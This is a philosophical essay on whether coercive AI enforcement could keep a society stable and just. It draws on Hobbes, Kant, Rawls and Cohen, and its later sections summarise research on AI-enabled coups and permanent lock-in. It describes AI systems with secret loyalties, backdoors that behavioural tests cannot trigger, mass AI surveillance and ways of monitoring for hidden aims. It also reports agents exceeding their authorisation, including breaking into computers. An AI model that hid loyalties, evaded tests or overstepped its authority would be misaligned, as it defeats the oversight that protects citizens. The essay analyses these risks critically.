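With ten fines available, evasion isn't worthwhile if 41 or fewer people try it, because the expected fine is then above 9.7. If 42 or more refuse together, the officials have too few fines to deter them, and each does better by continuing to refuse. The officials can therefore be sure of restoring order only if at least 59 of the hundred citizens pay willingly. This is the kind of mixture of willing payment and enforcement that Klosko has in mind. With a hundred fines available, nobody's willingness makes any difference, so a gradual increase in enforcement capacity can eventually produce an order that citizens' attitudes no longer affect.

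Rawls accepts that a well-ordered society keeps some penalties, mainly for assurance and seldom for use. Weithman (2023), in *Stability and equilibrium in political liberalism*, agrees that penalties can stabilise an agreement but says that Rawls prefers another way. In *A Theory of Justice*, each citizen does best by giving their sense of justice priority when others do. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. It needs no Hobbesian sovereign, so citizens keep their society just through their own free actions. On this account, the penalties reassure people who already want to comply.

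A perfect deterrent is seldom used. If the controllers' system catches everyone, hardly anybody will break the rules and there will be few fines to collect. The rare use of penalties therefore does not show that Weithman is right about their purpose.

Weithman also replied to Klosko that Rawls was interested in the stability of conceptions of justice, not of regimes. Klosko (2015), in *Stability*, grants that this is mostly true but points out that Rawls's first mention of stability in *A Theory of Justice* concerns a scheme of social cooperation. That sentence partly supports both of them. It applies "stable" to a working social arrangement, as Klosko says, but it also requires people to act *willingly* on the arrangement's basic rules.

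The dispute affects the strength of Rawls's case for his own principles. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he compares them with a rival conception that keeps the equal liberties but replaces the difference principle with a guaranteed minimum income. The guarantee removes the worst risks, so the argument for the difference principle has to rely more heavily on stability. Klosko replies that democracies are already very stable, and that a small improvement would not be worth giving up higher average incomes. He allows that someone might value free allegiance for itself, as an expression of autonomy, but says that this depends on the kind of comprehensive doctrine Rawls had promised to do without. That conclusion seems hasty, because Rawlsians can appeal to the idea that citizens are free and equal, which is part of the political conception.

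Klosko's argument offers the controllers only limited support. The countries he describes have elections and extensive rights, and he stresses how far they are from rule by force. He shows that a sufficiently just society can use a fair amount of coercion, but he doesn't claim that coercion alone could keep a society stable.

### Independence from one another

Hobbes and Gray argue that enforcement can secure peace. Immanuel Kant's political philosophy suggests it can also secure justice among private people. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says that everyone has one innate right, freedom, by which he means independence from constraint by another person's choice, so far as this is compatible with the same freedom for everyone else. Justice is then a condition of mutual independence, which depends on what people do to one another, not on their motives. If a man leaves his neighbour's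 bicycle alone only because he fears the police, she can still ride it wherever she likes. The threat does not wrong him either, since it only stops him from interfering with her freedom.

Sanctions also give people the assurance they need. Kant thinks that nobody has to respect other people's possessions unless he has some assurance that they will respect his. No private person can provide this by enforcing his own opinion about who owns what, because that would subject the others to his judgement. People therefore need a public authority over all of them. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant writes that even a nation of intelligent devils could set up a state.

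If justice is mutual independence, Pallikkathayil's argument loses its first premise, that principles of justice state fair terms of cooperation. People can be independent of one another without acting from shared principles. For example, a threat that keeps a thief away from a woman's house gives her full independence from him.

However, the argument does not extend to the people who make and apply the law:

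1. A person is independent only if nobody else can direct her life by private choice.
2. Sanctions can stop her neighbours from doing this.
3. Legislators, judges and police control the sanctions. If they use them as they please, she depends on officials instead of on her neighbours.
4. Sanctions against those officials require other people to apply them, and she might come to depend on those people in the same way.
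5. So either some people with power must keep to the law without anyone forcing them, or the people with power must be able to check one another.

Kant recognised the difficulty. In an essay of 1784 on universal history, he wrote that man is an animal who needs a master, and that the master is another animal who needs a master. He thought this the hardest problem facing the human species and doubted that it had a perfect solution. (He nevertheless denied that subjects had a right to rebel, even against a ruler who abused his power.)

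On this view, the test case only partly succeeds. An AI system that detected every theft and fraud might make the subjects more independent of one another than the citizens of any actual state. But they would depend entirely on the controllers, who could withdraw any of their freedoms. Rawls's complaint that the subjects lack political liberty is similar, but meeting the Kantian complaint requires something that reliably holds the controllers to the law, not a sense of justice in most of the subjects.

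### Who restrains the sovereign

AI enforcement would improve on Hobbes's sovereign in reach and cost. A seventeenth-century ruler could punish only the offences that somebody noticed and reported, and had to pay the people who did the watching. A machine could watch everyone at once and might do it cheaply, which would move a society from the middle column of the table to the last. The sovereign would still work as Hobbes described, by changing what it is rational for subjects to do. (Machines might also change the answer to Hobbes's question about what could force an army to obey.)

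This leaves open who would restrain the sovereign. Hobbes thought that nobody could. He argued that putting the laws above the sovereign means putting a judge above him with the power to punish him. That judge would then be the real sovereign and would need another judge above him, without end. Hobbes concluded that the sovereign is not subject to the civil law, adding that someone who can repeal a law can free himself from it whenever he likes.

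The controllers are in that position with their enforcement system. They could program it to apply the law to themselves as well as to their subjects, but if they could also change the program, it would restrain them only as long as they wanted it to. Otherwise, either someone else could change it and would have final authority, or nobody could correct its instructions when they turned out to be wrong.

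Hobbes was optimistic because a monarch's wealth and strength come from those of his subjects, which gives him an interest in their prosperity. This offers subjects some protection against a greedy ruler, but less if the ruler's wealth comes from machines.

Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, uses game-theoretic accounts of "self-enforcing" democracy to argue that self-interest alone can sustain a democratic settlement, even as power changes hands. On these accounts, restraining rulers requires neither a judge above them nor a sense of justice among their subjects. The political scientists Sonia Mittal and Barry Weingast give four conditions for such a settlement. It must place limits on the state. Each group must expect to do better with it than without it in the long run. Citizens must be willing to defend it against leaders who break it, including the parts that protect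 other people. They must also expect one another to join in, because nobody can resist a government alone. Under these conditions, a party that loses an election accepts the result because it may win the next one. The winner respects the rules because it expects enough citizens to turn against it if it does not.

Basu offers this as a correction to Rawls, who thought that a modus vivendi could last only while the balance of power stayed favourable. The correction is convincing for parties that take turns in office, but less so for the two churches, because a church with a settled majority of 80 per cent may never expect to need the protections it gives the other.

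A self-enforcing democracy also avoids Hobbes's endless series of judges, because rulers enforce the law on citizens, who in turn enforce the settlement on rulers. But this works only if citizens can see that a ruler has broken the rules and can act together against him. The same AI system that holds the subjects of the test case to the law could stop them from organising, and the controllers would then have nothing to fear from breaking the law themselves. Before accepting such a system, even a purely self-interested subject would want to know what would happen if the controllers or their successors stopped treating people well, and Hobbes could tell her only that a civil war would be worse.

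## The view that justice does not depend on lasting

Rawls and Hobbes disagree about what should hold a society together, but both think a political theory has to explain how a society could last. G. A. Cohen (1941–2009), a Canadian socialist philosopher who taught at Oxford, thought that whether a society could last had no bearing on what justice is. In *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), he argued that Rawls had confused justice with the rules a sensible society would adopt.

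### Principles of justice and rules of regulation

Cohen separates *principles of justice*, which state what justice is, from *rules of regulation*, which people adopt to govern their common life. People choose rules for their expected effects, and justice is only one of the effects they want. They also want rules that are easy to administer, easy to understand and likely to last. People do not choose principles of justice in this way, just as they do not choose whether the earth is round.

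One of Cohen's examples is Britain's council tax, which puts homes into a few bands by value. In an English town, the owner of a house valued at £121,000 pays the same as the owner of one valued at £159,000, and more than the owner of one valued at £119,000. A tax that followed values more closely would be fairer, but it would require much more precise valuations. The bands may therefore be a good rule, even though they are slightly unjust.

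Cohen thinks that Rawls's imagined choice of principles could at best produce rules of regulation. As Mandle (2009) explains in *Cohen on Constructivism (Chapter 7)*, Cohen accepts that people choosing rules should consider whether everyone can know them and whether they will last, but he objects to Rawls calling the result justice.

Cohen supports this with a general argument about facts. When a fact supports a principle, something must explain why it does, and he holds that the explanation contains a further principle that does not depend on that fact. Cureton illustrates this in *Justice and the Crooked Wood of Human Nature* with a promise to attend a friend's recital. The promise is a reason to go because people should keep their promises. If someone defends this principle by saying that keeping promises makes people better off, a further principle has to explain why that matters. Cohen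 thinks the series must end in principles that rest on no facts. People's unwillingness to keep certain terms is a fact, so he concludes that it cannot help determine what justice fundamentally is.

A Rawlsian can accept most of this argument. If Cohen asks her why people's unwillingness counts against a principle, she can answer that people should live together only on terms they could all willingly keep. Her answer holds whatever terms people turn out to be willing to keep, so it could be the last principle in Cohen's series. A review of *Rescuing Justice and Equality* credits Thomas Pogge and Samuel Freeman with the similar point that Cohen's argument allows a fundamental principle to apply only if certain facts hold. The argument about facts therefore doesn't by itself show that justice is independent of stability, and Cohen needs his more direct objections to the stability test.

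### Three objections and their replies

Cohen's first objection is that stability is a practical constraint and no part of justice. Suppose two sisters have an equal claim to a house. The elder threatens to contest it in court for years unless she gets 60 per cent, and the younger, who cannot afford a lawsuit, settles for 40. The settlement may be wise and may well last, but the younger sister would be wrong to conclude that this makes it fair. The philosopher Chris Bertram, replying to Mandle on Cohen's behalf, says that people who give up some fairness for a lot of stability should be clear that they are doing so.

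Rawls would agree about the sisters, because the younger one accepts 40 per cent only from a position of weakness. Mandle also denies that Rawls is looking for the best rules all things considered. If Rawls were, he could let people trade fairness for the glory of God or the preservation of a cultural heritage, but he holds that such aims must give way to fair terms among free and equal persons. On this reading, stability matters to Rawls because, according to the cooperation argument, terms that people could not willingly keep are not fair. He does not treat it as a separate benefit that could justify some unfairness.

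This reply works only if the purpose of principles of justice is to state terms of cooperation. Bertram answers that Cohen would deny that justice has any purpose, since a value is what it is and treating it as a means to something else distorts it. Mason (2012) thinks the disagreement is mainly about what principles of justice are *for*, and he suggests that they might let us evaluate states of affairs without prescribing anything. Weithman (2023), in *The Stability or Fragility of Justice*, thinks that Cohen's objections largely fail if we grant Rawls's account of the task of such principles, but that is a lot to ask Cohen to grant.

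Cohen's second objection is that we can say, without contradicting ourselves, that a society is just but will not stay just. Suppose a country that recently overthrew a dictator has fair laws and a fair distribution of income, but most of its judges and police officers still think as they did under the old regime. A visitor might describe the country as just and also predict a coup soon. If lasting were part of what "just" means, the visitor would be contradicting himself.

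But Rawls can say the same thing as the visitor. His test concerns the support a conception of justice would win from people raised in a well-ordered society. The judges and police officers grew up under a dictator, so their disloyalty is poor evidence about the conception. In *Rescuing justice and stability*, Weithman also allows for fragile just societies by conceding that Rawls's arguments for the stability of a just society were more limited and tentative than Rawls acknowledged. Cohen had thought this conclusion inconsistent with Rawls's theory. Weithman thinks it is useful, because the points where the arguments fall short are also where actual, unjust societies need strengthening.

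Cohen could restate his objection to concern principles instead of a particular society by saying, "These principles are just, but no people would willingly keep them, even if they had grown up under them." This does not sound like a contradiction, and Rawls cannot answer it by appealing to a well-ordered society because it is already about one. He can still call the statement false. A commenter on Mandle's essay, discussing a similar argument, points out that people can meaningfully ask whether the evening star is the morning star, although they are the same object. Cohen's statement could likewise make sense and be false, but Rawls can show that it is false only by using the premise about cooperation that Cohen rejects.

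Cohen's third objection is that people's unwillingness to comply may be a fault in them and not in the principles. He compares Rawls to someone who makes a test easier because some students struggle to pass it. Cureton gives the example of Abraham Lincoln, who in 1861 supported a proposed constitutional amendment to protect slavery in the states where it already existed. Lincoln may have been right to make the concession, but slaveholders' threats had no bearing on whether slavery was unjust.

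The slaveholders have no veto under Rawls's test either. They resisted abolition because slavery had given them property and privileges, and nobody would have acquired those interests in a society that had long secured equal liberty. Cureton also thinks that Cohen gets the order of Rawls's argument wrong. Rawls begins with moral ideas of a citizen as someone who cooperates with others, and of society as a fair system of cooperation. He derives his principles from these ideas, and only afterwards asks whether actual people can live up to them and whether the principles can be stable for the right reasons. This weakens the charge that Rawls waters down justice, but does not fully answer it. If Rawls would revise his principles when they failed at the later stage, facts about human weakness would still affect what he called just.

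Suppose, finally, that people in general are too selfish to keep to just terms, however well their institutions have brought them up. Cohen can say that a distribution is unjust even if no human society could improve on it, so he does not need to blame anyone, which would seem odd if nobody could have done better. A Rawlsian would have to fall back on the cooperation argument.

### Incomes without the stability test

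If Cohen is right, AI enforcement does not change how just the distribution in the test case is. The incomes would be equally just if every subject willingly defended them, or if the regime were going to collapse next week.

However, Cohen would not call these incomes fully just. The controllers follow the difference principle, whereas he thinks distributive justice is some kind of equality. In his view, it is unjust for some people to have less than others through bad luck, including the bad luck of being born without a rare talent. He accepts that there is often good reason to allow an inequality that benefits the poorest, but he thinks this makes the difference principle a sensible rule of regulation, not a principle of justice.

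It is less clear what Cohen would say about the subjects' lack of political liberty. He acknowledges that there is more to justice than distribution, but according to the review of his book, it contains virtually no discussion of political justice. He could consistently hold that the controllers wrong their subjects by denying them a vote, but not that the regime is unjust *because* its subjects would not willingly support it.

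Cohen's view also changes the purpose of the stability test to identifying which rules are workable. Willing support then matters because rules often break down without it. AI enforcement could therefore help a set of rules pass the test, just as a cheap and accurate way of valuing every home would weaken the case for council tax bands.

Better enforcement might even make a society more just. According to *Cohen on rescuing justice from the difference principle (ch. 4)* (2009), Cohen thinks that imperfections in the human will can make it prudent to adopt rules that leave society less just than it could be. If a machine could make people comply with more demanding rules, there would be less need to compromise. But rules of regulation must also consider values other than justice, so Cohen could still reject the machine for its effects on people's freedom or privacy.

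### Could a machine replace an egalitarian ethos?

Cohen also thought that a just society requires more of its citizens than obedience to just laws. The difference principle lets a doctor earn more than a gardener if the extra pay is necessary to make her practise medicine and her work benefits the poorest. Cohen argued that the extra pay is often necessary only because the doctor refuses to work for less. If she accepted the ideal behind the principle, she could do the same work for ordinary pay, and the state could spend the difference on the poorest. He therefore wanted citizens to share an *egalitarian ethos*, an attitude that leads them to consider equality in everyday choices, such as which job to take and how much pay to ask for.

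The usual reply is that people should be free to choose their own work. In *Rawlsian Incentives and the Freedom Objection*, Lang (2016) uses Cohen's example to set out the problem. A woman, here called Sarah, would most like to be a doctor on £50,000 a year. Her second choice is to be a gardener on £20,000, which is the equal wage, and her last is to be a doctor on £20,000. She would not be miserable in any of these jobs, but the community gains much more if she works as a doctor than as a gardener. The last row of the table adds a case in which the state compels her.

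| What Sarah does | Equal pay | More useful work | Free choice of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practises medicine for £50,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gardens for £20,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Practises for £20,000 because she thinks she ought to | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to Cohen |
| Practises for £20,000 because the state compels her | Yes | Yes | No |

Cohen prefers the third row. He argues that a person who acts from moral conviction still acts freely, and he asks why a duty not to take advantage of one's talents should restrict freedom in an objectionable way if the duty not to kill does not. Lang replies that freedom of occupation is important enough to count against there being such a demanding duty. *Occupational Choice and the Egalitarian Ethos* (2013) contains a related argument that the ethos, even though no law enforces it, threatens people's autonomy in choosing their work.

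The comparison with killing is also a problem for Cohen, because states enforce the prohibition on murder by law rather than leaving it to conscience. Lang suggests that Cohen may find it harder than he thinks to avoid legal enforcement of occupational choice.

Cohen rejected forcing people into jobs, which he called "Stalinist forcing", but accepted progressive taxes on the talented. *Freedom of occupational choice* (2008) explains that he objected because it would be invasive for a state to gather and act on information about people's preferences for different kinds of work. The state would need to know, for instance, whether Sarah really hated medicine or was only holding out for more money. An AI system might be able to work this out from her messages without asking her. This would take less effort than an interrogation, and she might not notice it, but it would be hardly less invasive.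 The article proposes instead that conscripting people into jobs is wrong because they have a right of self-ownership. That explanation would apply even if the state knew Sarah's preferences because she had published them.

Even if the controllers could force Sarah to practise medicine, they probably would not have satisfied the demand for an ethos. Cohen imagines people who share manna from heaven equally because they think that is right. An extra piece then falls on Jane's plot. She cannot move it, so she destroys it, because she thinks it unfair to have more than the others for no good reason. Cohen calls her "a remarkably just person". (Mandle suspects that she is showing solidarity, and thinks she would be foolish to do this if she lived in complete isolation from the others.) If a machine had destroyed the extra piece before Jane could decide what to do, the shares would still have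 been equal, but Jane would not have acted justly.

Enforced compliance could therefore produce the distribution that Cohen calls just, but it could not make people just. How much he should mind depends on why he wants the ethos. If he wants it only because it produces the right pattern of benefits and burdens, the controllers' system could replace it, though people would lose their freedom. The system could not replace it if he also wants people to treat one another justly.

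Johannsen finds a tension between Cohen's two criticisms of Rawls. Cohen says that, to be consistent, Rawls must extend the difference principle to personal choices. But Cohen also says that the difference principle is only a rule of regulation, and Johannsen thinks that if this is right, the charge of inconsistency fails. Johannsen agrees with Cohen that ultimate principles of justice apply to personal choice, and so thinks Cohen would do better to base the ethos on equality itself. Subjects of the test case would then have a reason to follow the ethos whichever rule the controllers had adopted.

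Arneson (2003) judges both norms and coercion by their consequences. In *Equality, coercion, culture and social norms*, he argues that coercion for the sake of equality can be morally acceptable, but that coercion would be undesirable if informal norms could achieve the same result. He could therefore allow the controllers to enforce a fairer distribution while regretting that they had to. Cohen has a further reason for regret, because if doctors are unwilling to work for ordinary pay, he has to give up equality, useful work or free choice of occupation.

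## Whether AI can replace the people a ruler depends on

Cohen could judge the incomes in the test case without knowing how long the regime would last. Its duration matters more to a Hobbesian, who defends the controllers because they keep the peace. An old argument implies that they could not keep it by force alone, since a ruler needs other people to apply that force.

### Guards, officials and workers

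The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic version of this argument in *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*. He was surprised that the many obey the few so easily when the many are stronger, and concluded that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. A Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion". Fear could not be the foundation of his power, because one man can personally frighten only the few people within his reach. To control everyone else, he relies on what people think of his authority, or on what each supposes the others think.

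Hume's "opinion" covers more than moral approval. It includes the belief that a government is useful and at least as good as any other that could easily be set up, as well as the belief that the ruler has a right to power. A guard who thinks the emperor is a brute might still serve him because he expects a civil war if the emperor falls. Hume also says that a government is very secure even if the belief in its usefulness prevails only among "those who have the force in their hands". His argument therefore shows that a ruler needs some people's cooperation and cannot get all of it by frightening them, but not that a lasting regime needs most of its subjects' endorsement.

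Hobbes saw the same difficulty. In *Behemoth*, his dialogue about the English civil wars, a speaker considers using an army to make people obey the law, then asks, "what shall force the army?" Hobbes estimated that the trained soldiers in the counties would have made an army of 60,000, enough to keep the peace if Charles I had really commanded them. He did not, and he was overthrown and executed. Cromwell used the army that had beaten the king to expel what remained of Parliament. After Cromwell's death, General George Monck marched his troops from Scotland and restored the excluded members, which brought back the monarchy. Even Hobbes did not rely on force alone. His remedy was to have the universities teach people their duty to the sovereign.

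Hume's remark about what people suppose others think helps to explain why armies change sides so suddenly. Suppose that a ruler has ten battalions and will survive a revolt if at least six obey him. Each commander only wants to end up on the winning side. All ten may despise the ruler and still obey, because each expects the others to. A rumour that five have deserted could make the rest desert within hours. But the ruler can secure the whole army by replacing six battalions with machines that always obey. He will then survive whatever the other four do, so their commanders do better by obeying too.

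A ruler also depends on civilians. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed a civil servant named Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Most of Germany's generals refused to fight the rebels, so the elected government fled. But many officials would not carry out Kapp's orders, and workers began a general strike. Kapp gave up within a week, and the republic survived.

| People the ruler needs | What they do for him | How they can refuse | What might replace them |
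|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders | Pass on orders and hold units together | Join a coup, or stand aside from one | AI systems that plan and direct operations |
| Soldiers and police | Use force | Desert, or decline to fire | Armed drones and robots |
| Officials | Collect taxes and apply the law | Delay, resign or tell the press | AI systems that handle cases |
| Workers | Produce goods and revenue | Strike | AI systems and general-purpose robots |
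| Engineers | Build and repair the machines | Sabotage them or give them hidden instructions | AI systems that develop other AI systems |

### Replacing them with machines

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how the replacements in the last column could happen. The paper, written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, assumes AI far more capable than any that existed in early 2025. These systems would surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and public administration, and could control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. The paper is mainly about seizing power, but a ruler already in power could use the same AI and robots to keep it.

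Armies might automate because their rivals did. A head of state could then ask, with some justification, that the machines obey him as commander-in-chief. If developers trained the machines to follow both the law and his orders, without settling which takes priority, some of them might follow an illegal order. Human soldiers in established democracies seldom attempt coups, partly because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

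Officials can use their discretion, refuse an order they think illegitimate, or expose it. An AI system would do these things only if its developers had made it do so. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add that governments leave many legal powers unused because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would remove that limit, and a leader could then enforce neglected laws against his opponents.

Strikes would matter less if machines could do the strikers' jobs. The paper cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies would also have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered, as sometimes happens in countries that depend on oil revenue. The new ruler could also replace the allies who had helped him to power with AI, so he would not have to consider his guards'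 opinion, as Hume's emperor did.

This depends on how people design the machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training military AI to refuse illegal orders, dividing command so that nobody controls enough force for a coup, and buying systems from several independent suppliers. They also suggest, more tentatively, that only human soldiers should deal with an uprising by a country's own citizens. Each measure would restore some of the chances to refuse that automation removes. The controllers would leave these measures out, but they would need the permission of the legislators, officers and engineers handing over control, who would be the last people in a position to refuse.

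The engineers are a particular problem for a ruler who cannot check their work. The paper describes AI systems with *secret loyalties*, which appear to serve an institution while they pursue someone else's interests. An executive at an AI company might order his AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. If a government then bought weapons that those successors had designed, its machine soldiers would be loyal to the executive. The danger to the controllers is smaller if they run the AI company themselves, although they still depend on one another. Any of them may be able to block an order that several must approve, but if one can command the machines alone, the others are safe only as long as he chooses not to harm them.

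### The argument for a permanent order

A regime with loyal machines might survive its subjects' hostility for a while and still fall when its founders died or the world changed. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how an order could last much longer. Its subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The argument is roughly this:

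1. AI systems can store a detailed specification of almost any goal.
2. Error correction and scattered copies can preserve the specification indefinitely.
3. With enough time and effort, developers can align AI systems with the goal, meaning that the systems reliably pursue it.
4. An institution made up of such systems can prevent or correct later changes in what they pursue.
5. If the institution has overwhelming economic and military power, nobody on Earth can overthrow it.
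6. So people could build an institution that would pursue almost any goal they chose for millions of years.

The first step requires AI systems to preserve more than a text can. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of gene editing. But the founders of an institution could spend years discussing hard cases with an AI system, and their successors could question that system whenever a new case arose. The founders might also leave detailed digital copies of their brains, if that became possible.

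Computers can keep such a record intact by comparing copies. Suppose that each copy of a stored digit has an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong in a year, and that the computer resets every copy to the majority value each New Year's Day. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong after one year is

3(0.01)²(0.99) + (0.01)³ ≈ 0.0003.

With five copies, it is about 0.00001. A fire or flood can destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also keep copies in many places.

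Aligning the systems is harder, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that people knew less in 2023 about controlling advanced AI than about controlling one another. But they think an institution of this kind would face an easier version of the problem than developers usually do. It would need only human-level AI, and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods because it could forbid faster competitors. It could also test its systems in many simulated emergencies and study their internal computations, which an emperor could not do with his guards.

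Error correction protects a record from damage but does not stop a system from changing its aims as it learns. The institution could therefore reset its systems often and have versions that have learned less supervise those that have learned more. Before an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original, brief each differently, and have them vote.

The institution could suppress opposition by assigning a human-level AI system to watch each person who might oppose it. In 2022, renting eight advanced chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person all year would cost $87,600. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman report that computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper every decade, so ten years of similar progress would reduce the cost to between $292 and $14,600. They doubt that a dominant institution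 would need to go so far, since it might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, or from leaving for space without permission.

### Why earlier regimes fell

No government has lasted anywhere near this long, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that the usual causes of collapse might not apply to an institution run by AI.

Foreign enemies have destroyed many regimes. Hitler's intended thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by their example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat, but the controllers govern only one country, so they still face both.

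Rulers also die, and their successors may want something else. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but Anders Sandberg's analysis indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Both could be right, because most dictators may lose power before old age kills them, while those who die in office give their successors a chance to change policy. AI systems would not age, so an institution that relied on them for its decisions would not need successors.

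New technology can change what people value. Farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect this to stop once people have invented everything important. They think that even before then, a dominant group with loyal machines would be too far ahead for an invention to bring it down.

A rebellion can succeed because a regime's supporters join it or stand aside, as in Hobbes's England. If AI did these supporters' jobs, rebellions could no longer succeed this way. But rebels have sometimes won even when a regime's supporters stayed loyal, and an institution could prevent this only by being far stronger than its population.

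Given these replies, past instability is a weak guide to what AI-run institutions could do. The replies cannot rule out causes of collapse that nobody has encountered, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not claim that their list is complete. They are also discussing what would be feasible, perhaps only some time after AGI arrives, and not what is likely. They consider the arguments about storing goals and suppressing disruption solid, and are less certain about alignment and drift. They are especially confident that stability could last millions of years on Earth, because an institution could survive that long by forbidding all change. They put the probability that stability is feasible for a trillion years at 20 per cent or more.

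A regime that lasted three centuries without its subjects' endorsement would contradict the claim that every lasting order needs most people's willing obedience, so the test case need not last anything like a million years.

### A constitution enforced by AGI

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes what such an order might look like. In his scenario, a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution aligns an AGI with it. The power then either puts the AGI in charge of the country or makes all military and police machines refer disputes to the AGI. It keeps copies of the AGI in several places and, as other systems learn and change, reloads the original to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution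 means.

An arrangement like this could bind the controllers as well as their subjects, but it would not solve Hobbes's problem of who restrains the sovereign. Final authority would lie with whoever could amend the constitution, or with the AGI if nobody could.

MacAskill thinks a regime would not need permanent control from the start. Leaders who were very likely to stay in power for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

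Doubling the length of each term is not enough by itself to make the regime last forever. Suppose the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in every term. Ten terms would cover 10,230 years, but the regime's chance of surviving all of them would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and it would almost certainly fall in the end. If the risk also halved with each term, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, the regime's chance of lasting forever would be about 81 per cent. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on leaders becoming better at holding power as their terms get longer. He thinks better technology would allow this by letting them predict threats and prevent rebellions.

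MacAskill is not confident that events like these will happen, but he considers a global hegemon "reasonably likely" in the decades after AGI. He also thinks it fairly likely both that extensive control over the future will become possible this century and that some people will try to exercise it. He expects the variance in how valuable the future could be to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. These are one philosopher's judgements about events without close precedents, but they go further than the earlier paper's claim about feasibility.

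Neither argument depends on what the constitution contains. The goals that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say an institution could preserve include making decisions democratically, banning certain weapons, revering a particular religion, and always doing what a certain group of people would have wanted. They point out that a regime able to prevent revolutions could still let people change the system by voting. The same machines could protect elections in a society with full political liberty or help the controllers prevent elections altogether. If both systems lasted a thousand years, that would not be evidence that either was just.

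### Whether the machines would stay loyal

An emperor could never be sure what his guards were thinking, but the controllers of an AI enforcement system could run it through thousands of staged crises and examine its internal computations. If they found that it spent its time trying to work out whether it was being tested, they would have reason to suspect it.

Behavioural tests can miss a flaw in an AI system, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman illustrate with a problem from cryptography. A computer can quickly multiply two very large prime numbers, but nobody can recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time. Someone who knew the primes could build a system that behaved perfectly until it saw them, and no tester could find the primes to trigger the flaw. They propose supervising a system whenever it meets an input that nobody could have tested, and searching its internal computations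 for hidden aims. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for transparency could achieve a high degree of it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* is less reassuring. It describes the deceptions that developers could train into AI in 2025 as basic and easy to discover, but raises the fear that later ones would be extremely hard to detect. Finnveden worked on both papers, and they conflict less than they seem to. The auditors in *AI-Enabled Coups* may have weaker AI than the company they inspect and only partial access to its systems, whereas the institution in the earlier paper has the best AI in the world and as much time as it likes. The controllers would probably begin more like the auditors, with systems that other people had built. If the first systems they used for checking were secretly loyal to someone else, those systems could approve successors with the same loyalty.

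Having several AI judges vote would not solve this. Suppose that five judges each misread a rule in 10 per cent of cases. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong in less than 1 per cent of cases. If they are copies that all make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong in 10 per cent, the same as a single judge. Giving the copies different briefings might make their mistakes more varied, but they would still share any flaws in the original.

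In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that some of their advanced agents had exceeded their authorisation, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers during tests. A ruler who handed his police force to such agents would be taking a serious risk. The incidents do not show that reliable enforcers are impossible, because these companies were competing to develop products and had not spent decades perfecting one system for one task. They also offer the ruler's subjects little comfort, because an agent that goes too far in pursuing a task is dangerous to everyone, unlike a soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd.

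### Cases the founders did not foresee

A system could remain loyal to its instructions and still have to interpret them. Suppose the controllers guarantee freedom of worship. A century later, a church begins asking its members to have a procedure that leaves them unable to doubt its teachings. (MacAskill thinks people may one day be able to alter their own beliefs in this way.) The controllers never considered whether freedom of worship included a right to give up the ability to change one's mind.

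The institution could ask a fresh copy of the original system, but the copy would first have to learn about the procedure, and its answer might depend on who explained it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest some signs that new information may have corrupted a system's aims. The system's conclusions might plainly contradict what the founders wrote, or a less informed copy might reject them after hearing an accurate summary. Copies that heard the same arguments in different orders might also reach different conclusions.

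If the copies could not agree about the church, the institution could choose a safe answer, though probably not the best one, and then keep the troublesome arguments away from its systems. A cautious enough institution might halt philosophy altogether, or even technology, and so preserve values that would not survive examination.

This is awkward for a regime that means to treat people well, because it may need to learn that it has been treating some of them badly. A rule that nobody may eat pork is easier to preserve than an intention to do what is good for people. The controllers could let their system learn more about their subjects' needs, but they would then have to tell a better understanding of benevolence from a change in the goal.

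Somebody would also have to settle the disputes that remained. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider several arrangements for AI systems that must interpret rules:

- The systems could follow what the authors of the rules intended. That would give the authors too much power, because they might have had intentions that nobody else could find in the text.
- The systems could follow the rulings of a committee. If they obeyed it without exception, the committee could use them to take over.
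- The systems could make their own reasonable reading of the text. They might then act on a loophole that everyone else had missed.

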